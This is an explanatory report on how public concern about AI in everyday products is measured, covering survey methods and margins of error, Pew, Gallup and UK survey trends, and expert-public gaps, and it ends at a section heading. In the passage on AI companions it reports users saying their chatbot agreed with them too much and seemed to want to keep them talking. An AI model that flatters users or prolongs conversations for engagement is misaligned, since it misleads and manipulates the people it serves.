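# Public concern about AI in everyday products: how it is measured and how it compares with what happens

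## What public concern about AI is, and what it is not

Public concern about AI is what people say they worry about when asked in polls, interviews or questionnaires. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published from 2011 onwards. More than half appeared in 2023 or 2024, and nearly 60% relied on surveys. The largest group, 99 studies, dealt with AI in general rather than a particular use.

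Most people, however, encounter AI in particular products. They type questions into chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini and read the AI summaries above search results. Social media and video services use AI to choose what appears in people's feeds, and smart speakers use it to understand spoken requests. Public agencies also use software to make or support decisions, such as which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. All of these count as everyday products here, and all are deployed systems, meaning that the public uses them or is subject to them, unlike a system in a laboratory test. Claimants don't choose to have software score their benefit claims the way people choose to open a chatbot, and many may never learn that the software exists.

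### Four things a researcher can record

Stephanie Stewart, 53, teaches science at a junior high school in Sunset, Utah. She regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, and she is deeply concerned about its effects on children. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed her for the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which covered a national poll of 2,140 adults. In that poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A researcher adding Stewart to a dataset could record four different things about her.

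Pollsters can measure a person's concern about AI with a fixed question. The Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of respondents chose "more concerned".

Whether a person uses AI, how often and for what are separate from her concern about it. Surveys usually rely on people to report their own use, which is less exact than it looks. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), one in ten US adults could not say whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. A company's usage logs avoid that problem, but they cover only that company's product and don't record how users feel.

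A reported harm is one that a person says they have suffered or witnessed. Stewart reports none in the Associated Press story. She would have reported one if she had told an interviewer that a pupil failed a test after learning false facts from a chatbot. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of the chatbot users surveyed said they had felt manipulated, which also counts as a reported harm. Because these reports are testimony, they can be wrong about what caused a harm, and they leave out harms that people didn't notice.

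The last is a social outcome, a change in a population that researchers can measure apart from anyone's opinion. For Stewart's worry, an obvious measure would be the test scores of Utah's schoolchildren. Her answer to a question can't replace this measurement, because she sees only her own classroom. To tell whether AI affected the scores, researchers would also need to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what the scores would have been without AI.

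A single survey can collect the first three, as Rainie and Anderson of Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center did in May 2026. They asked whether AI would weaken bonds between people, whether respondents had used a chatbot in the past week, and how using one had made them feel. But the four need not rise and fall together. Stewart is worried and uses AI anyway. A claimant whose file an agency's software wrongly flagged may not be worried about AI or have any harm to report, but a proper audit of the agency's decisions would show the error. So the level of public concern, high or low, is poor evidence of the level of harm.

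### Concern for whom, and for when

Worry about AI's effect on oneself is different from worry about its effect on everyone else, and good questionnaires measure the two separately. Gottfried and colleagues asked the same people two nearly identical questions, one about AI's impact "on society" over the next 20 years and one about its impact "on you, personally". Forty percent expected a negative effect on society, and 31% expected one on themselves.

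The 20-year horizon also matters. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he pictured driverless trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. This is anticipatory worry, which is concern about a harm that a person expects but has not experienced. Employment figures for 2026 can show whether truckers are losing work now, but not whether Theusch is wrong about 2046. Worries about the present, such as a parent's worry about what a chatbot is telling a child this week, are easier to check, and a score that combines the two kinds will be hard to compare with any outcome.

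### Dread, and the influence of media on other people

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied what, besides the damage a technology does, makes people worry about it. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked four groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a service club, and experts) to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Raters gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items.

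The experts' ratings followed the death estimates so closely that the experts seemed to use "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay groups' ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The clearest example was nuclear power, which the League members and the students ranked as the riskiest item and the experts judged far less risky.

Part of the explanation was that lay people had disasters in mind. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, whereas an official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The rest was that lay people considered more than the number of deaths. All four groups also rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much dread it inspires. Nuclear power was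 rated at or near the bad end of every scale. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk judgments almost perfectly from the ratings of dread and lethality and people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' judgments.

The nine characteristics overlapped a good deal, and a factor analysis (a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings) reduced them to two. Slovic later named these "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unfamiliar or hard to observe. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) concluded from this research that regulators who do not understand how people think about hazards may write well-intended policies that fail.

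The League members and students were not a random sample of Americans, so their exact rankings do not carry over to the public, and the study predates chatbots by four decades. Still, several of the characteristics fit AI. It is new, many people feel that they have no control over it, and some of its uses are involuntary, so we would expect a fair amount of concern even where measured harm is small. That concern is not necessarily mistaken, because people can object to having no say in a decision while judging its harms accurately. For many worries about AI, such as weaker friendships, experts also have no agreed measure of harm to compare with the public's view.

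A second finding relevant to the gap between self and society comes from research on mass media. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, Davison (1983) proposed that people generally think a persuasive message affects others more than themselves. He added that people act on this belief, so a message can have consequences simply because some people expect it to sway others. Later researchers have repeatedly found this gap between self and others, although it tends to be larger among college students than in random samples of the public. *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* surveys this literature.

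Davison wrote about the third-person effect in mass media, but the idea extends naturally to chatbots where the worry is that AI will mislead or manipulate people. Rainie and Anderson asked how confident respondents were that their "fellow humans" would keep their ability to think critically, and 55% were not confident. Because the question was about other people, the third-person effect could easily have influenced the answers.

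A difference between people's concern for society and their concern for themselves does not by itself show that anyone is biased. If AI eliminated one job in ten, every worker could correctly expect job losses, and nine in ten could correctly expect to keep their own job. Some gaps, however, must involve error. If 70% of people believe a chatbot sways them less than it sways the typical person, at least 20% of people are wrong, because only half can be less easily swayed than the typical person.

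### How a poll turns answers into a percentage

Most figures on public concern come from samples, and their reliability depends first on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random. Pew recruits its panel by mailing letters to randomly selected households from a US Postal Service list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and asks for the adult in each household whose birthday is next. Panel members later receive individual surveys. In an opt-in panel, people choose to sign up to take surveys.

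Inviting people at random does not guarantee a random sample of respondents, because many people decline. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 87% of the panel members Pew invited took part, but the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who ignored the original letter, refused to join the panel or dropped out of it, was 3%.

Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Adults under 30 made up 723 of Pew's 5,119 respondents, or 14%, but they are about a fifth of US adults, so each of their answers has to count as roughly 1.4 on average. Pew weights by age, education, race, region, party affiliation, voting and how often people use the internet. Internet use is relevant here because people who are rarely online may well feel differently about AI. Weighting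 cannot correct for differences in characteristics that nobody measured.

Even a perfect random sample would miss the true figure by a little, purely by chance. The margin of error describes how much. For a simple random sample, the usual formula at the 95% confidence level is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, 95% confidence means that if pollsters ran the same survey 100 times, the result should fall within the margin of the true value in about 95 of them. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest.

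The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 US adults about AI in February and March 2026. For a result of 50%, the simple margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,330) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The published margin is 3.5 points because the survey is weighted, and counting some people's answers more than others' makes estimates less precise. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, here 1.68, and multiply the simple margin by its square root, which gives 2.7 × 1.30 = 3.5. The 1,330 weighted answers are about as precise as 790 answers from a simple random sample. A result of 50% is thus compatible with anything from 46.5% to 53.5% in the population.

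Subgroups have wider margins of error. Each half of the Annenberg sample, with about 660 people, had a margin of roughly 5 points. Changes over time are also less certain than single figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a second wave of 1,320 adults from June and July. If its margin was also about 3.5 points and the two samples were independent, the margin for a change between the waves is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or nearly 5 points, so a rise in concern from 50% to 54% could be noise.

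The margin of error covers only chance. It leaves out the people a survey cannot reach, the effect of question wording, and respondents who are not candid. Courtney Kennedy, who directed survey research at Pew, called it a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). Election polls show the size of the problem because they can be compared with the vote count. According to Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error*, researchers who examined 4,221 late-campaign polls found a real margin of 6 to 7 points, about twice the usual stated figure. Polls about AI cannot be checked this way, because nobody counts the true number of worried people.

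A question must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. Even a huge, flawless sample cannot make up for a question that doesn't. Pew's question about excitement and concern, for example, measures the balance between the two feelings, not the strength of either. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and has no enthusiasm for it belongs in the same response category as someone who lies awake worrying about it.

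People mean different things by "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked what kind of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, while others mentioned search engines, virtual assistants or social media. Two people who both say that AI worries them may therefore be thinking of different technologies. Biały and colleagues found that researchers are also imprecise, often using the terms perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. Acceptance, for instance, means willingness to use AI, and Stewart shows why that is a poor measure of favourable opinion.

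### Who uses the answers

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Surveys Considered Harmful* that US policy and strategy documents on AI frequently cite survey results, and that surveys have also influenced AI policy in the United Kingdom. Legislators have another reason to follow surveys, because voters' priorities affect their chances of re-election. AP-NORC asked people how they feel about the pace of AI, which goals the government should put first, and which party they trust on the issue.

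Companies use surveys to guide product design and their own technology policies; Tahaei and colleagues give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Companies' interest in concern is often commercial: they want to know whether people will use a product and what puts them off. Pollsters such as Pew publish for the public, journalists and decision-makers, and Pew takes no policy positions.

Campaigners take positions, and their polls reflect what they need to know. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) draws on polling in battleground congressional districts, and the organisation also publishes guidance on political messages. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI policy group AIPI, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Leaving out adults who are unlikely to vote makes sense for anyone trying to persuade Congress, but the result is not an estimate of what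 the whole public thinks.

Academic surveys can also be loose about what counts as a representative sample. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 14 claimed to have one, but they used the term inconsistently. In 38 of the 44, the researchers got no feedback from participants while designing the study. Respondents could choose among the worries listed but had little chance to name one that was missing.

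## How worried the public says it is

To find out whether concern about AI is rising, pollsters have to ask the same question in much the same words for years. Pew Research Center has asked American adults its question about excitement and concern over AI six times since 2021. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
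| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 15 points over the whole period, 14 of them in the eight months between the second and third surveys. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be noise. The share who felt more excited than concerned halved, again mostly before August 2023. During the eight-month rise in concern, the group with equally mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5, so many people with mixed feelings seem to have become mainly concerned.

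Changes in Pew's methods probably did not produce the jump. The 2021 question began with an explanation that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech. Pew dropped that explanation in 2022, and the answers barely changed. Pew surveyed its panel entirely online until June 2024, almost a year after the jump, and has since taken some answers by telephone.

The most obvious explanation for the rise is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the second survey. The timing fits, but the polls can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other AI news in those months, such as the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Personal experience was probably not the main cause. According to Gottfried and colleagues, only 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023, so most people knew it from news coverage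 and conversation. By February 2026 that share had reached 44%, while overall concern was about the same as in 2023.

Still, the flat line may hide deeper worry, because the question doesn't measure how strong people's concern is.

### A series that dipped and came back

Bentley University and the polling company Gallup ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% chose "more harm than good" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In 2026, 52% chose equal amounts of both and 9% chose more good than harm.

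Pew's figure for concern went from 52% to 50% over the same two years in which Gallup's fell by 9 points. A 9-point drop is too large to put down to chance in a national poll of ordinary size. The two questions measure different things, since Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects and Pew asks about their feelings. Perhaps some people decided that AI was doing less damage than they had feared but felt no better about where it was heading.

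Both series show that Americans were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023. The change in Gallup's figures therefore depends on the starting year. Negative opinion rose 8 points from 2025 to 2026, but it was no higher in 2026 than in 2023.

Gallup also found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, but their opinion of it did not improve. Slovic's research on risk might lead us to expect worry to ease as a technology becomes familiar, so this result makes it harder to argue that people dislike AI simply because it is strange to them. Americans have also come to think better of AI's abilities. Since 2023, the share who say it is worse than people at driving a car has fallen by 7 points, and the shares who say the same about financial and medical advice have fallen too. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has slipped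 to 27%, from 31% in 2025, though it is still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

### Sharper worries in late 2026

Answers to questions about particular effects of AI have changed more than answers about overall feelings. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, and 2% thought it was too slow. They also found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected AI to make it more secure.

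Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about the speed of AI had grown. The shares of people expecting AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years had also risen sharply.

Other pollsters found a similar mood that autumn. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on a poll by ABC, the Washington Post and the research company Ipsos, published on 21 October. In a December Reuters/Ipsos poll, 52% of Americans considered AI bad for humanity, up from 47% in August, according to the Russian news report *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (Lenta.ru, 2026).

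The Lenta.ru report links this increase to recent failures in American transport and banking systems. That may be right, but the poll can't establish it, because much else happened between August and December, including a national election campaign. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the margin of error on a change between two polls of about 1,000 people each is more than 4 points. A 5-point rise would only just exceed it.

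### Young adults caught up with their elders

Pew's overall figure has been steady since 2023 partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the share who are more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
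| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023, concern rose steadily with age, and the oldest group was 19 points more worried than the youngest. By 2026 that gap had shrunk to 4 points. Concern had risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, who became the least worried group.

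If adults under 30 made up the same share of Pew's sample in June as in February, about 490 of them answered. The margin of error on a change between two groups of that size is at least 6 points, so the rise from 47% to 55% in one year is only slightly larger than chance could produce, while the rise from 39% in 2024 to 55% is well beyond that.

In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. Over the same year, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

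Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, so lack of contact with AI can't be the reason. Concern about jobs is a likelier reason, since young adults have become much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Park also found that young adults accounted for the growing worry about schools and the environment.

It is less clear whether individuals changed their minds. Between 2021 and 2026, the oldest under-30s turned 30 and people who were teenagers in 2021 joined the group. Some of the rise could come from a more worried generation reaching adulthood, and figures for age groups alone can't separate that from individuals becoming more worried.

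### Democrats and Republicans changed places

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they felt more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Republican figure had dropped 9 points since 2023 while the Democratic one had climbed. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

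Democrats have since become much more worried than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI are very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September 2026. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and a different question, so its figures don't extend Pew's series, but those differences alone can't explain a 24-point gap.

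The partisan reversal is clearest on regulation. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found, this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and people asked about "the U.S. government" may well have been judging the president. If so, many could have changed their answers without changing their view of AI.

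That explanation works less well for companies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The national total was 59% in both years, so it doesn't show these shifts. Some Democrats may associate AI companies with the new administration, and some may have become more worried about the technology itself. The survey doesn't show how many belong to each group.

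In Gallup's surveys, Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other political group does, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any party group.

### Other countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI when Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in the spring of 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, and 16% in South Korea.

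Ipsos surveys people in around 30 countries about AI for its annual AI Monitor. In the 2024 edition, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Stanford University's widely quoted AI Index republished these figures in 2025, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

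Part of the pattern in Ipsos's figures, which people often sum up as richer countries worrying more, may come from its samples. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that its respondents in countries such as India and Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. People like these are the most likely to gain from AI. Pew interviews people in person or by telephone in most countries, which avoids much of this problem, and it still finds large differences between countries.

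Wealth is another possible explanation for the differences between countries, but at best a partial one. People in fast-growing economies have seen new technology arrive together with rising incomes, while people in rich countries may feel that they have more to lose, especially if they do office work that AI can do. But South Korea, a rich country with a large office workforce, was the least worried country in Pew's survey, and Brazil, which is much poorer, was among the most worried.

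Trust in government is a third possible explanation. People who expect the government to control a technology have less reason to fear it, and in the United States the party that lost confidence in federal regulation also became more worried about AI. But the cause could run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI may judge their government's efforts more harshly. The comparison between countries has the same weakness.

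### The public and the people who build AI

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 members of its panel and 1,013 AI experts who had published on AI in the United States. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Among the public, 44% expected a positive effect on medical care and 24% on education.

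Researchers at University College London surveyed a larger group in the same summer. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had written recent AI papers, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 completed questionnaires. Respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations, so AI company staff were a minority. The response rate was 7.6%, and researchers with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

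In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the British public thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons too precisely, because their sample was global and the public one was national. However, they found no substantial differences between the answers of UK-based researchers and those of the rest.

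Researchers and the British public disagreed much less about what could go wrong. Given the same list of possible negative effects, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The groups disagreed far more about benefits. Some 36% of the public said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

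Explaining the risks better may not calm the public, because AI researchers know the technology well and pick out much the same dangers. They differ from the public mostly in believing that AI will also do people good. Researchers may understand the benefits better, people who expected little from AI may never have entered the field, and researchers' views may be influenced by having careers that depend on AI's success. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

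Most AI researchers are not simply positive about AI either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who sorted people by how much risk and how much benefit they saw. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw a great deal of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. A single question about the balance of risks and benefits could easily hide these differences, because someone who sees a lot of both and someone who sees little of either could give the same answer.

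O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use came first (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. They see this as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who names misinformation as their top worry may still take extinction seriously, and the coders counted worries about keeping AI under human control (another 4%) separately. The survey also closed in July 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

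In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of 76 academics and industry professionals with those of 212 members of the public in 2025. They criticise Pew's comparison for relying on members of a survey panel, but Pew recruits that panel at random. Their own respondents came from university mailing lists, Reddit, social media and a website where people answer each other's surveys, so their percentages are a poor guide to what the wider public thinks. Ninety percent of the public respondents opposed letting companies train AI on publicly available copyrighted work without the owner's explicit consent. So did 64% of the practitioners, many of whom stand to benefit from the practice.

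## Concern about particular products

Most polls that track public concern ask about "AI" in general. Respondents have to give a single answer covering chatbots, self-driving cars and software that reads hospital scans, and nobody can tell how much each one contributed. When pollsters name the product, the level of concern varies. In a UK survey from late 2024, 39% of people were concerned about police use of facial recognition and 75% about driverless cars.

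A general question about AI is also likely to miss some products. Only 2% of the Americans surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues named social media as the first kind of AI that comes to mind, and fewer than 1 in 200 named driverless cars. People may well think of these products when prompted.

### Eight uses of AI in the UK

The UK figures come from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. NatCen, a social research organisation, carried out the fieldwork and describes it in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* It used a panel that it had recruited at random through earlier studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey. In October and November 2024 it invited 5,650 panel members, and 3,513 (62%) took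 part, 222 of them by telephone. As with Pew's panel, the 62% leaves out people who declined to join the panel.

National samples usually include too few people from small groups to support firm conclusions about them. The researchers therefore recruited extra people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the results to correct for the extra numbers. They wanted at least 380 people from each minority ethnic group but got 433 Asian respondents and only 198 Black respondents, because the panel had 353 Black members to invite.

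All respondents read the same definition of AI and then answered questions about eight uses of it. They said whether they had heard of each one, how beneficial it seemed and how much it concerned them, and they picked specific benefits and drawbacks from a list. (A separate question covered online harms such as scams and deepfakes, which 67% said they had met.) These are the results for six of the uses:

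| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Saw it as beneficial | Were concerned | Most common specific worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% | Police relying on it too much (57%) |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking (66%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% | Patients missing out on human contact (82%) |
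| Assessing eligibility for welfare | 18% | 47% | 59% | Officials relying on it too much; ignoring individual circumstances (60% each) |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% | Isolation from replacing human contact (68%) |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% | Unreliability (69%) |

The other two uses were software that estimates a person's risk of cancer from a scan and software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Although 86% saw the cancer software as beneficial, 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily.

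People rated benefit and concern separately for each use. To calculate a net benefit score, the researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, then averaged the results. If the ratings run from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "very", someone who finds driverless cars fairly beneficial (2) and very concerning (3) scores −1. A positive average means that benefits outweigh concerns. Cancer scans scored 1.34, facial recognition 1.17, general chatbots 0.38, robotic care assistants −0.07 and mental health chatbots −0.56. Loan assessment also had a positive score, while welfare assessment and driverless cars had negative scores.

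Like Pew's question about excitement and concern, the score shows only a balance. It can be low because people see little use for a product, even if they aren't especially worried about it. Among people with few digital skills, 38% were concerned about general chatbots, compared with 47% of the public, but only 41% saw them as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public.

### What changed since the first survey

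The first survey, in 2022/23, covered 17 uses of AI, according to slides by Roshni Modhvadia, a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The second repeated six of them. People saw about as much benefit as before in most of these uses, but they were more concerned. Concern about AI in welfare assessment rose most, from 44% to 59%.

In 2024, benefits outweighed concerns for only three (cancer scans, facial recognition and loans) of the six AI uses covered in both surveys, down from five in the first survey. The earlier figure may be four, because according to another passage in the same publication, concerns outweighed benefits for welfare assessment both times.

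The Ada Lovelace Institute treats these comparisons as indicative, since each survey had different respondents and the first left out Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population, so adding it can't explain a 15-point rise, though other differences between the samples could account for some of it. Worry about personal data may also explain part of the rise, since the share worried about the safety of personal information in welfare assessment went from 19% to 33%.

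### Uses that few people have heard of

Public services already use AI to help assess welfare claims, but only 18% of the UK public had heard of this. For AI in loan decisions, the figure was 24%. Neither figure had risen much since the first survey.

Only 18% of the public had heard of AI in welfare, but 59% were concerned about it. At least 41% of the public, and so most of those concerned, had therefore learned of it from the questionnaire. Their answers are reactions to a short description and could easily change once they learn what the software does or encounter it in their own claim. A general poll about AI would reveal even less about concern over its use in welfare, because people can't consider a system they don't know exists.

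For six of the eight uses, people who had heard of the use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, income and other characteristics. The exceptions were facial recognition and general chatbots. The link may not mean that awareness reduces worry, because people who like technology probably also read more about it. Publicity about welfare software, for example, might not make anyone more comfortable with it.

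Low awareness also limits research on people's experience of AI. The researchers asked about personal use only for chatbots, because people would struggle to say whether AI had played a part in, for example, a decision about their loan.

### Chatbots, search summaries and smart homes in the United States

In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots, and 24% did so daily. The most common use was looking things up, which 42% of all adults did, compared with 20% who sought medical advice, 10% who sought emotional support and 4% who wanted companionship. Users mostly thought chatbots made them more productive and better informed. Of users, 13% said chatbots helped their relationships, 15% said they hurt them and 72% said they did neither.

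The 51% of adults who didn't use chatbots rated five possible reasons and could call more than one a major reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, concern about how their personal information would be used for 54%, distrust of chatbots' answers for 45%, not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%, and fear of being judged for 3%. About 28% of all adults therefore avoided chatbots at least partly because of privacy concerns they considered a major reason. The list didn't include jobs, the environment or objections to AI in principle, so the results can't show how many people avoid chatbots for those reasons.

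AI search summaries reach more people than chatbots do. Sixty percent of adults read them, including 72% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* covers a separate survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. One in five found the summaries extremely or very useful. The summaries appear above search results without people seeking them out or signing up, so reading one is weak evidence of liking it.

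AI in the home is less common. In the February survey, 35% of adults had a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell with AI features, 13% a robot vacuum that uses AI and 11% a thermostat that uses AI. Pew reported who owned these devices but not how owners felt about them. Some owners may not know whether their devices use AI. When Pew told thermostat owners that some models use AI to learn heating patterns and asked whether theirs did, 4% weren't sure.

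### Companions and phones

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on who counts as a user. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are companion users, while Pew found that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. Elon counts anyone who used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves, which two-thirds of its companion users had done. Only 20% of them had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet users, which is close to Pew's figure.

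Lee Rainie and Jason Husser, who directed the survey, screened 4,268 people from YouGov's opt-in panel in May 2026 to find 1,000 companion users. Of these, 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, 27% that it seemed to want to keep them talking, and 15% that it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. These answers describe experiences, so they are closer to reported harm than to concern. Only 7% said that AI sometimes made them feel lonely, but a majority expected it to increase loneliness and isolation in society. People who avoid companions, perhaps because they worry about them, weren't in the sample.

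Users of AI companions don't seem to guard their privacy closely. Only 31% had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations were private, yet 39% had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people.

Phone makers have promoted AI heavily, but many of their customers don't want it. SlashGear's *New Report Shows Just How Few Users Actually Want AI* reports that the market research firm Circana found 86% of US adults knew about the AI functions on their devices and 35% wanted nothing to do with them. Nearly two-thirds of those opposed said their devices already did everything they needed, and 59% mentioned privacy. People who don't use chatbots also cite lack of need or interest most often, followed by privacy.

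A 2025 survey by the technology site CNET had similar results. It sampled more than 2,200 US adults, according to the data graphics site Voronoi. The share worried about privacy when using AI on a phone rose to 41%, from 34% the previous September, according to EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay*. Only 11% would upgrade their phone for AI features. Companies commission and publish this kind of research mainly to predict sales, and a customer who won't pay for AI isn't necessarily worried about it.

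### Why some products worry people more

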